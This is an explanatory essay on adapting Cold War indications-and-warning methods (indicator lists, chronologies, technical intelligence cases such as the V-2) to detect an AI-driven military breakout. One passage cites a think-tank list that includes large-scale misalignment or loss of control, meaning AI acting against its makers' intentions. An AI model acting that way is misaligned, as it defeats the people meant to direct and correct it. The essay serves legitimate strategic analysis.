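# Adapting indications-and-warning intelligence to detect an AI-driven military breakout

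## What an AI-driven military breakout would be

Indications and warning is the intelligence discipline that tracks signs of a coming threat and alerts decision-makers while they can still act. To warn of a surprise attack, its classic subject, analysts list in advance what an enemy would have to do before striking, such as calling up reservists or moving fuel forward, and then watch for those steps. Strategists have recently begun to worry about a different threat, a military breakout in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) gives a rival's armed forces a sudden lead that other states have no time to offset. No public record shows that this has happened, so arguments about it draw on the history of older weapons and on what current AI systems can do.

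A *breakout* occurs when a rival moves from a known military position to a markedly stronger one faster than others can respond. A development counts as a breakout only if the advantage is large, it arrives before others can respond, and real forces can use it. A development that fails one of these tests may still matter a great deal.

The size of a breakout is hard to judge because nuclear weapons limit what most military advantages can achieve. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He writes that war between major powers used to resemble a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win by force, but that nuclear weapons made it more like an auction. Each side bids the risk of nuclear war it is willing to run, and a state that is losing on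 the battlefield can still raise its bid. On this view, even an enormous lead in factories or drones would not let a country safely invade North Korea. A lead in drones could still decide smaller conflicts. Azerbaijan's early use of them, for example, helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. "Markedly stronger" could therefore mean a lead big enough to win a regional war, such as one over Taiwan, or a much bigger one that would strip a rival of its nuclear deterrent.

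Whether a new capability arrives fast enough to be a breakout depends on how long the defender needs to respond. Suppose a state needs a year to field a new targeting system. That could be a breakout if the defender needs three years to disperse its launchers, but not if it needs only six months. Fearon's real-world case is the American force in the western Pacific, which Chinese missiles already threaten. Better targeting would worsen the threat, but submarines and mobile launchers would reduce it again if the defender had time to adjust or could use the same AI itself.

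Practitioners stress the test of usability. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at the AI developer OpenAI interviewed senior national-security figures for *AI and International Security* (2026). The interviewees often named adoption by militaries and institutions as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

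### From a research result to a fielded force

A research breakthrough is at most the beginning of a breakout. Fearon imagines an AI system that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Somebody still has to build the factories, settle the production processes and make many small decisions about both. Once the drones exist, an armed force must make thousands more decisions before it can operate them, and the people making those decisions want different things and hold information that others lack. Fearon regards this as a hard limit on collective choice that a more intelligent AI would not remove.

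A *fielded capability* is one that operational forces have, have trained with and can use. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, treats fielding as a condition of strategic surprise. It argues that advanced AI could bring such surprise only after a military has integrated AI applications into its own capabilities.

### How a frontier model works and reaches a military system

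The AI at issue is mostly *frontier models*, which are among the most capable models in existence at a given time. A frontier model is a neural network, which produces its output through many layers of simple arithmetic using a very long list of numbers called *model weights*. The weights are close to random at the start of training. The developer's computers repeatedly feed the network examples, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. A later stage rewards outputs that succeed at a task, such as a program that runs correctly, so that the network improves by trial and error. Training and running models require processing capacity, called *compute*. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the largest current models use more than ten billion times the compute of the largest models of 2010, and performance has risen steadily with compute.

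They also conclude from this history that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, will solve a problem if someone can measure success at it and supply enough compute and data. This lesson applies to every military use. Developers can score thousands of hacking attempts, since a program either breaks into a test computer or fails to, but they have no way to score thousands of attempts at a war.

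A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, in as many copies as the computers allow. Some developers publish the weights, and a model released this way is called an *open-weight model*. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. A developer or a government can also use a model before any public release, or without one (*internal use*). Since autumn 2024, developers have offered models that use extra compute to reason before they answer, which makes many tasks achievable that are impossible with less reasoning.

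A model on its own takes in text or images and returns text. To make it useful in war, engineers connect it to data (satellite images, radar tracks, supply records) and to software that acts on its output by searching a database, drafting an order, running an intrusion tool or passing coordinates to a weapon. Much of this has to happen on closed military networks, so the model and the computers that run it have to be there too. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, listed three needs in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025): sufficient compute, the right networks, and operators who can use the technology and experiment with it.

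By November 2026, frontier AI was advancing from week to week. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of developers' own announcements, dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Anthropic itself reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well a model operates a computer. The model also ranked first on the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

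The models that developers restrict are more informative about military uses. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to business customers of its security product. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, but such figures do not measure what an armed force could do with the model.

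Most strategic writing focuses on more advanced systems than these: *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, and *superintelligence*, which would far exceed it. A breakout could happen before either exists. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist who is sceptical of dramatic claims, notes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that militaries could have many of the benefits of machine speed well before AGI.

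### Four routes to an advantage

**Cyber operations** require the least new equipment. The attacker needs a capable model, compute and access to the target's networks, but no newly manufactured weapons. Mitre describes the extreme case as a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that the victim cannot strike back in kind. Fearon sees the greater military danger in one side clearing intruders out of its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications, surveillance and targeting. This would greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while. He does not know whether such an operation is realistic, or whether anyone could carry it out without the enemy noticing beforehand.

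There are good reasons for doubt. Weisiger points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in the Ukraine war, where Russia has every incentive to use every cyber capability it has. He adds that AI has no reliable way to cross an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. Damage to command systems would also tend to be temporary, so an attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack. The Firefox result is evidence that AI can find many flaws, but not that an attacker could reach a guarded military network, stay there undetected and disable it at a chosen time.

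**Faster command and targeting** would turn sensor data into decisions and aim points sooner than human staffs can, and for more targets at once. A force could start with existing satellites, radars and missiles, but it would need computers and data links where its units are. It would also use up its missiles faster. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting favour the defence, because an attacker has to cross ground and expose itself.

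Quick decisions can also be bad ones. An article in Foreign Policy (2026) warned that general-purpose systems such as large language models fail in novel ways and are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. An enemy would look for these weaknesses. Even if AI identified a commander's best available gamble, the risk would remain. Weisiger recalls the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on the Allies misreading the main line of advance. Had they recognized it sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the attackers.

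**Autonomous forces in large numbers** are the route that most clearly requires new hardware. AI matters here because it removes the need for a skilled human behind every machine. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), examines four contests that AI could tilt: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the report's central example, in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller force of better ones under a mathematical model from the time of the First World War.

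Frederick Lanchester's square law, the best-known model of that period, shows why numbers matter so much. Let *A* and *B* be the number of units on each side, and *a* and *b* the rates at which a single unit on each side destroys enemy units. If every surviving unit can fire at any enemy unit, side A loses units at the rate *bB* and side B at the rate *aA*. The quantity *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger term wins. A force outnumbered two to one therefore needs units four times as lethal to be evenly matched.

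The result holds in the model, where every drone can reach a target and nobody jams its radio link. Weisiger observes that both sides in Ukraine have countered drones with jamming and netting, and that firepower is so heavy that no system survives long. The rate of resupply then limits what even a very well-directed swarm can do.

**AI-accelerated weapons research** could produce the largest military advantage. Pruet and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a century of progress. The US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines deter attack because they are hard to find. Before the last of them made its first deployment, undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

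The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* raises a similar concern. It argues that AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then build enough hardware to make a strike on an enemy's nuclear forces a realistic option.

Fearon thinks such a strike would remain out of reach. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, with no way to rehearse them, so he doesn't see how any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, or station missile submarines in large inland lakes where enemy anti-submarine forces can't follow. The research can be done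 largely on computers and in laboratories, but someone has to build the sensors and weapons it leads to. Software that searches the output of existing sensors for hidden launchers is a partial exception, though it can only find the launchers, not destroy them.

### How plausible is a breakout?

The case for taking a breakout seriously starts from what Mitre calls a "wonder weapon", a decisive capability that emerges suddenly and gives an advantage to whoever has it first. He asked the senators what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could provide, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, went much further, predicting that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage "perhaps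 comparable only with nuclear weapons". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how that could happen. A state with a large enough lead in AI would interfere with its rivals' AI development, then build an economic lead, an industrial one and eventually a military one.

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the contrary argument that AGI would not automatically give a state more power. The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. A state would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means, which could sometimes prove unworkable. CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the global information environment,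 new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control (AI acting against its makers' intentions), and downstream political effects. Only one of the five is directly military, and some could weaken the state that first developed AGI.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Mitre also testified that, judging by the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. The remaining dispute is whether the conversion step almost disappears for any application. Cyber operations are the best candidate, since they already use the kind of labour that a million programmers would provide. The step is long for drones or undersea sensors, and the industrial build-up in the IAPS sequence would take time and be hard to hide.

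AI could produce a military advantage fastest in cyber operations and targeting, but that advantage may be brief because defenders can patch, disperse or disconnect. The most lasting advantages depend on factory production, which gives others more time to respond. On present evidence, a short-lived breakout in cyber operations, timed to a regional war, is more plausible than one that cancels a major power's nuclear deterrent.

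### Warning of an attack and warning of a capability

Warning of an attack concerns what a rival is about to do, while warning of a capability concerns what it could do if it chose. A breakout calls for the second kind, possibly long before any decision to fight. An analyst warning of an invasion is estimating a real date, because an invasion starts at a specific time and the preparations for it are costly to sustain. With a breakout, it can be unclear which event to date: the end of a training run, the first successful test, the first equipped unit, or the point at which enough units have the system to change the outcome of a war.

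AI capability is harder to measure than ships or missiles. It "escapes easy counting" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), and existing assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. A model can also fail at a task and later succeed with the same weights because its operator allowed more compute for reasoning, so even its owner cannot assign its capability a single value. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that people will recognise superintelligence slowly and in stages. CNAS divides the competition into phases, from both powers pursuing AGI to both possessing it, but concedes that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable.

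Experts disagree about dates even for technology that private companies develop partly in public. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s and that armed forces would need more than a few years after that to integrate it widely. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton 2026) reported experts saying that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

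A mistaken date for a breakout can do harm. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more for stability than the true rate of progress. Mitre warns that misjudgement could lead to arms build-ups or pre-emptive strategies, which some writers say include sabotaging the rival's projects. A false alarm about a capability can last for years because no particular day refutes it, whereas one about an invasion usually ends when the predicted day passes without an attack. CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of frontier systems, and analysts can at least put dates to some of these inputs and thresholds.

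## How warning analysts use indicator lists

Cold War warning analysts spent their careers putting dates to a rival's steps towards war. American agencies began listing those steps in about 1948, the year the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. In *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, Grabo (1972) repeats a story, without vouching for it, that President Truman was worried by conflicting reports about Soviet plans and asked who was keeping track of the indications. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government for three decades, wrote the handbook as a classified text for analysts. A public abridgement, *Anticipating Surprise*, followed (Grabo, 2002).

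Grabo's method depends on distinguishing indicators from indications. An *indicator* is a step, written down in advance, that analysts expect a rival to take if the threat is developing. An *indication* is evidence that the rival has actually taken it. For example, "the enemy recalls reservists" is an indicator, and a report of men queuing at an induction station is an indication. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an insider's description of the American system, defines an indicator more strictly, as a major action that the Soviets *must* take before they are ready to fight. Grabo also lists steps that a rival may or may not take. Analysts can conclude that a rival is not ready if a compulsory step has not happened, but they learn very little from the absence of an optional one.

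### From a feared event to a list

The analyst first chooses which event to warn about, because almost anything abroad could call for a warning of some kind. Grabo's handbook concentrates on military action by hostile states and leaves coups and kidnappings to other parts of the intelligence system. An internal memorandum, *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), defined strategic warning as the earliest possible warning that the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China or North Korea was considering military action beyond its borders, or was using its forces there in ways that risked a confrontation with the United States.

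The analyst starts with the event and works backwards to what it requires. Logic is enough to work out the minimum, since any attacker has to provide combat supplies, move or at least alert its forces, and give the order. Knowing the particular enemy's doctrine adds detail. If a unit's mobilisation plan calls for trucks from a local enterprise, Grabo expects the unit to take them before it goes into combat. If the law lets the army hold recalled reservists for only three months in peacetime, holding them longer may indicate a secret wartime decree.

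Analysts get the best material for an indicator list from watching the country it covers prepare for a real military operation. American analysts learned a great deal about Soviet mobilisation and supply from the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and they revised their lists afterwards. Crises that ended without fighting were less useful because analysts could not be certain which moves had been real preparations.

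A heading such as "mobilisation of manpower" is too broad for anyone to look for, so the analysts broke it into a dozen or more specific actions. Patton describes a plan for several kinds of list. A general list would name the major actions, and functional lists would give details on subjects such as ground forces, civil defence, military medicine and the weather service. Other lists would be written for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for example, might notice that some subway stations were closed and fire engines were missing from their usual places, which could confirm a suspicion that civil defence preparations had reached a late stage. Rail travellers would have a list of things visible from a train window. Another set would name units whose slightest activity mattered, such as an air transport unit suspected of existing only to ferry nuclear "pills" to operational commands.

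Early lists also sorted indicators by time. Patton's had four stages, running from the long-range build-up of particular capabilities to the actions just before an attack. Grabo reports that most later lists dropped the stages because they could mislead. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, whereas in Hungary in 1956 the Soviets made all their preparations in a few days. Analysts also dropped some very long-term items. Grabo's example of a doubtful item is the start of a programme to build many submarines, which reveals little about whether or when a war will begin. Dropping such items made sense for analysts worried about an attack, but anyone watching for a breakout would have to restore them, because the new capability is the event they fear.

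Someone then has to look for each item. Every collector in the field was supposed to have the list, but Grabo writes that in practice it was one more document to keep in the safe. When something ominous begins, collectors need specific instructions about their own area and relief from routine requests. Patton wanted regular monitoring of targets that might be minor in themselves, because a change there could reflect something important elsewhere. Riskier missions would be saved for periods of alert. When one major indicator turned up, headquarters would ask the field to look for the others that should accompany it.

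A report means little until the analyst compares it with normal activity. In *A Watchman for All Seasons*, Davis describes analysts building yardsticks of normal behaviour and becoming more concerned as several show unusual activity at once. But normal behaviour changes over time. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Soviet navy kept no year-round surface squadron in the Mediterranean. Afterwards it always had one there, and the squadron slowly grew, so activity that was abnormal one year became routine the next.

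Grabo points out that an agency that reports a normal situation every day will usually be right even if it has seen nothing, because things are normal about 95% of the time. Its readers may then assume that it would notice an abnormal day. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, with tanks and the equipment of whole missile regiments. American intelligence noticed only what happened at sea and in Cuba, and not even a rumour of the movement inside the Soviet Union reached the West. Grabo therefore distinguishes a true negative indication, where someone has looked and found that an expected step has not occurred, from a lack of information. A report of "Troop movements, negative" is useful only if the reader knows which parts of the country the observer covered.

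### What made some indicators better than others

Military indicators are generally better than political ones because a state must prepare its forces before it can fight, but may make threats with no intention of fighting. For years China reserved some of its most violent propaganda for places where it had no ability to act, such as Lebanon in 1958. Cost helps analysts tell a serious move from a bluff. Calling up half a million reservists for extended duty takes money and workers from the civilian economy, and a government that only wants to look threatening has cheaper ways to do it. Large military movements are also visible, particularly in open country and along main transport routes. A costly shift in national priorities can give the defender enough time to adjust its forces, even if it later fails to predict the hour of the attack.

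An indicator is of little use if the step it tracks has an ordinary explanation. Grabo judged indicators by their rarity, asking how often the step had happened in peacetime, including in crises that did not lead to war, and how likely it was except as a preparation for war. These questions are about *diagnostic value*, which is how much more likely an observation is if the threat is real than if it is not. Full national mobilisation, the formation of wartime commands and the release of nuclear weapons to commanders all have very high diagnostic value. Armies do not do these things for an exercise, so Grabo rejected the claim that all indicators are ambiguous.

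Troop activity near a border scores much lower. Davis recalls that American intelligence repeatedly warned about North Korea in the year before its army invaded the South in June 1950. Each time, the activity had turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres, so analysts had little reason to interpret it differently in June.

Few indicators are diagnostic, visible to outsiders and early enough to allow a response. An order to attack is the most diagnostic evidence, but outsiders almost never see it and it may leave only hours to respond. A shipbuilding programme is hard to hide and gives years of notice, but it has many possible explanations. The most useful indicators, such as a large recall of reservists, are reasonably good in all three respects.

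### Why analysts did not just count the ticks

Grabo writes that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning", though analysts with a long list may be tempted to count the items that have come true. Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and the best collection detects only a fraction of those, so war can be imminent when the count is low. A high count may consist of weak indicators, while two or three that are nearly unique to war preparations would justify much more alarm. Patton reports suggestions that a machine should store weighted indications and return a "temperature" reading with a predicted place and time of danger. His colleagues hesitated because the information was so uncertain and the weights even more so.

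Grabo recommends keeping a chronology instead. The analyst enters every odd report under the date the event happened, not the date the report arrived. This may show that a change in propaganda coincided with the first secret recall of reservists, which suggests that the same decision led to both. She also wants analysts to generalise from fragments. If one unit in the crisis area has drawn its ammunition, others probably have too. By contrast, the specialists who kept the official record of enemy units required positive proof of each unit, and took ten months to accept the first two North Vietnamese regiments to arrive in South Vietnam.

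She offers five questions for judging the whole pattern. Is the leadership committed to the objective? Could force achieve it, at least in part? Does the military capability exist, or is it being built? Have the other options run out? Is the risk tolerable? She answers yes to all five for the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia in 1968. For the Soviet Union and China in 1969, after the two had clashed on their border, she gives a firm yes only to the first, and no war followed.

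The questions work less well for Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel. Israel correctly believed that Egypt could not defeat it, and so thought an attack unlikely. But President Sadat had calculated, also correctly, that even a military failure would bring the political result he wanted. The questions also work poorly for the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba, because the risk was extremely high.

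Grabo already knew how these crises had ended when she scored them, so the exercise illustrates her reasoning but doesn't show that it can predict anything. Her claims about the method's record also need care. She calls the record demonstrably good and cites a colleague's reminder that indications analysts had correctly forecast the North Korean attack, but later in the same book she writes that "we were not even alerted to the possibility of the attack when it occurred". Her handbook may explain the discrepancy. By the spring of 1950, two small groups were gravely concerned that communist states were preparing aggression in one or more areas, but their reports had limited circulation and probably never reached policymakers. Their concern was also too general to count as a forecast of the attack in Korea.

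### Capability and intention

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends to do. Grabo accepts this rule for field commanders, who must be ready for anything the opposing force could attempt, but rejects it for national warning, because governments want to know what a rival will do. She also denies that capabilities are easier to judge than intentions. The United States considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces in the 1950s, and Chinese deployments to Manchuria before the November 1950 offensive were probably at least double most estimates. In Vietnam, analysts could often tell several days ahead that an offensive was coming without knowing whether the units involved could carry it out.

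She connects the two through cost. States do not ordinarily pay for a great build-up of combat power unless they expect to use it, so an extraordinary build-up is often the best single sign of intent. Much of the method depends on this inference, which in turn depends on the build-up having no other good use, as with half a million reservists who earn nothing while they sit in barracks. Capacity that pays for itself in peacetime would be much weaker evidence of a government's plans.

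### Strategic and tactical warning

The analyst's judgement has to reach leaders while they can still act on it. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, calls a warning *strategic* if it comes early enough for countermeasures, and *tactical* if the attack is under way or the forces are in motion and cannot be called back. A radar track of incoming bombers gives tactical warning. Strategic warning can come weeks or months ahead and need not specify the day of the attack. It does not reliably improve as the attack approaches, because most preparations may already be complete and the period just before the attack can look like a lull.

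Patton describes a series of warnings that become firmer as evidence accumulates. Analysts might at first convey only unease, later warn that hostilities could be imminent if certain further steps occur, and finally state their conviction that an attack is coming. Leaders must also act on the warnings. American intelligence first detected Chinese troops in Korea around late October 1950, and on 15 November an interagency committee reached a judgement that Grabo considers a substantial warning of major intervention. Nobody halted the American-led advance, and the Chinese offensive struck on 26 November.

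### The Watch Committee and its successors

The North Korean invasion led the United States to turn scattered efforts into a formal system. Within weeks the US Army was chairing a weekly meeting with the Air Force and Navy. The State Department, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI soon joined, and in January 1951 the group became the Watch Committee. A permanent joint staff, the National Indications Center, followed in 1954.

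When Patton wrote, the Center had a staff of 25, with intelligence officers at the rank of colonel or naval captain from each major agency and a duty officer at all hours. The weekly cycle began on Friday, when the Center and the agencies started screening reports. On Monday afternoon the staff compiled an agenda, and on Tuesday each agency held its own preparatory meeting. The committee met on Wednesday morning for two or three hours and drafted its conclusions during the meeting. Members cleared these with the agency heads that afternoon, desk analysts commented on the supporting evidence on Thursday, and the printed report went out on Friday. Patton admits the routine was sometimes cumbersome, but he thinks it taught people to settle disagreements quickly. Occasionally, a conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was summoned.

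In Grabo's experience, involving more people in reaching agreement often diluted the judgement, and the most accurate view in a crisis was often held by a minority within every agency. Footnotes recorded the dissent of a whole agency, so they could not show this kind of disagreement. *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* refers to a much-criticized "least common denominator approach". Officers who had taken part also wanted the system to concentrate on direct threats, especially from the Soviet Union and China.

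On 3 March 1975, a special assistant to the Director of Central Intelligence, who oversaw all the agencies, took over the job with a Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts. The staff could offer its own interpretation and record major disagreements. It planned to report monthly and issue warning notices when needed.

According to *National Intelligence Warning*, an article by an official of the National Security Agency, reviewers of the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 felt that the agencies had reported the indications but that nobody had turned them into a clear warning. The Director's remedy was the Alert Memorandum, which told policymakers explicitly about a possible development abroad. The agencies issued some 24 between September 1974 and August 1976, then none for more than two years.

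In August 1978 a study for the House intelligence committee urged the Director to put one person in charge of warning. He created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning to replace the dormant post of special assistant, and Richard Lehman was the first to hold it. These reforms gave named individuals more responsibility for issuing warnings but left the analyst's basic problem largely unchanged.

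### What the method assumes

Analysts who use indicator lists assume that the enemy has a procedure for going to war and that they can learn it. Nobody has observed the procedure for an AI-driven breakout. Analysts can still deduce some of the necessary steps, and armed forces will presumably follow familiar routines when they train operators and install equipment. Patton's colleagues were similarly unable to write a satisfactory list for missiles, but they expected to manage it once they had more experience with America's own missiles and more information about Soviet operations. A country could likewise study its own military's use of AI to learn what a rival would have to do, provided the rival took roughly the same approach.

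Grabo's chronologies also assume that unusual actions follow from a decision at the top. A software advance might happen without one. A company could train a model to sell to businesses, then discover that it was exceptionally good at breaking into networks. The government's decision to use it would come later and could leave few traces.

Long observation of normal behaviour is harder to replace. Analysts watched Soviet forces for decades, and their baselines still shifted from year to year. Rapid improvement is normal in AI, so a sudden jump is hard to distinguish from the trend. Internal use of a model may also leave outsiders with nothing to compare.

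The assumption of large physical preparations holds for only some kinds of breakout. Davis conceded that a Soviet surprise attack limited to missiles would need so little preparation that indicators might be virtually nonexistent. Grabo also accepts that a nuclear strike could in theory come with almost no visible preparation, though she writes that few analysts still expected one without some other military or political sign. A state that already had the necessary computers could install better intrusion or targeting software with even less visible activity. The data centres it required would be large and expensive, but they would also have commercial uses, so their cost would not reveal a military purpose the way a mass recall of reservists does. The classic list should therefore work best for detecting drone fleets and new undersea sensors, and worst for detecting cyber operations and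 faster targeting.

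## How intelligence services assess foreign military technology

Indicator lists help analysts notice a decision to fight. Other specialists, who work in *scientific and technical intelligence*, assess foreign research, weapons and technical capabilities whether or not anyone expects a war. Their work is closer than the classic indicator list to what warning of a breakout would need, because they try to estimate when a new capability will arrive.

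When a rival is developing a missile, for example, analysts start with the research, reading what the rival's scientists publish and noting who has stopped publishing. When engineers test the missile, its instruments radio measurements such as acceleration and engine pressure back to the ground. A foreign antenna can also record these signals, though the rival may encrypt them. If analysts obtain a missile or its wreckage, engineers take it apart, weigh the pieces and identify the materials. Analysts use all of this evidence to model the missile's range, accuracy and payload. Finally, they estimate when units will receive the missile and how many the factories can build, which depends on budgets, production problems and training as well as on the design.

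Taking equipment apart can overturn a confident estimate. Many Western analysts inferred from the Soviet MiG-25's speed records and large wings that it was a formidable dogfighter. In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected to Japan in one. The engineers who dismantled it found an airframe made mostly of steel and a radar built with vacuum tubes. The aircraft was a heavy, short-range interceptor that needed large wings to carry its weight.

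### The navigation beams of 1940

R. V. Jones, a 28-year-old physicist at the British Air Ministry, did much to establish the field during the Second World War. The best-known account of his cases is his own memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978), which may favor him.

In the spring of 1940, Jones had scraps of evidence that German bombers could find targets in the dark. A paper from a crashed Heinkel bomber mentioned a radio beacon called Knickebein and gave a compass bearing. In June, codebreakers showed him a German message that linked Knickebein and the German town of Kleve with a map position in the English Midlands. He suspected that the Germans were using two narrow radio beams. A pilot would fly along one, hearing dots if he strayed to one side and dashes if he strayed to the other, and would bomb where the second beam crossed it.

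One objection was that nobody had found a special receiver in the wrecked bombers, but an engineer who had examined one of them told Jones that its ordinary blind-landing receiver was far more sensitive than landing required. The other objection came from Thomas Eckersley, a leading authority on radio waves, who held that such short waves would not bend far enough round the Earth to reach bombers over England. Some officials then wanted to cancel a search flight planned for the night of 21 June, but Jones insisted on it. The crew searched the frequencies he expected and found a beam about 400 to 500 yards wide near Spalding in Lincolnshire, and a second one that crossed it near Derby, where Rolls-Royce built engines for British fighters.

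The flight settled the matter because Jones's theory predicted where the beams would be and on what frequencies, so finding none would have counted against it. The British could then start jamming the beams. Later that year they tried to jam a more advanced beam system but used the wrong audio tone, one its receivers were not built to accept. They learned of the error from a receiver recovered from a bomber that had come down on the Dorset coast.

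### The V-2 dispute

Three years later, the British had better evidence of a new weapon but handled it worse. In March 1943, hidden microphones picked up two captured German generals discussing large rockets. That June, Jones recognised a rocket in photographs of the research station at Peenemünde, a pale cylinder more than ten metres long, but Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, suspected a hoax.

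British rocket specialists worked with cordite, a solid fuel, and could not see how a cordite rocket would reach London from the continent unless it was enormous. Their difficulty follows from the rocket equation. If a rocket expels gas at speed *u*, and its mass falls from *M* at launch to *m* when the fuel is gone, the speed it gains is *u* ln(*M*/*m*), ignoring gravity and air resistance. A solid-fuel rocket burns its fuel inside the case, so the whole case must withstand the pressure and *m* stays high. A liquid-fuel rocket burns its fuel in a small chamber and can keep the rest in thin tanks, which lowers *m*.

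The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. It weighed about 12.5 tons at launch and about 4 tons when empty, including the warhead. With an exhaust speed of roughly 2 kilometres a second, it could gain about 2.3 kilometres a second. A rocket with the same exhaust speed that still had two-thirds of its launch mass after burning its fuel would gain only 0.8, and range grows roughly with the square of speed. Specialists who assumed a heavy case therefore estimated that the rocket weighed 60 tons or more and carried a correspondingly large warhead. Some doubted that the rocket existed because these figures were absurd. Isaac Lubbock, an engineer who had built a liquid-fuel motor in England, pointed out that the rocket could use liquid fuel, but the argument continued.

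Wreckage helped to end the disagreement about the rocket. A test rocket crashed in Sweden in June 1944, and the Polish resistance recovered parts of another. By late August Jones had put the rocket's weight at around 12 tons and its warhead at about one. The first V-2 hit London on 8 September. Cherwell had reasonably argued that a one-ton warhead was a poor return on such an expensive machine, but the Germans built it anyway. The British government had also acted before the specialists agreed on what the rocket was, sending bombers to attack Peenemünde in August 1943.

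### The American organisations that do this work

In the United States, the armed services divide this work by type of weapon. The National Air and Space Intelligence Center in Ohio covers foreign air forces and many missiles, and the Space Force's National Space Intelligence Center, founded in 2022 at the same base, covers threats in orbit. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center in Virginia studies ground forces and their equipment, while the Office of Naval Intelligence studies ships, submarines and undersea weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency has two centres, one in Alabama that specialises in missiles and one in Maryland that specialises in medical and biological threats. The Department of Energy draws on its weapons laboratories to assess foreign nuclear programmes, and the CIA follows foreign technology more broadly.

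This division suits hardware, but a general-purpose AI model that helps plan air strikes, aim artillery and search for submarines would concern several centres, and none would naturally be responsible for it. *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), a task force report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommended that the agencies make the analysis of foreign science and technology a core discipline, double the posts for targeting and collection in that field by 2023, and create an office to compare rivals' emerging technologies with America's.

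### Following research and recording signals in AI

Chinese AI developers publish a lot, so the first step is easy to apply to them, but their claims need checking. According to DeepSeek's own data, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran its own tests in April 2026 and put the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly.

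The origin of a capability can also mislead analysts. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through *distillation*, which trains one model on the answers of another, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A developer that relies on distillation can catch up quickly without a research breakthrough that analysts could notice. But it needs a stronger model to copy, so distillation alone is unlikely to produce a surprise lead.

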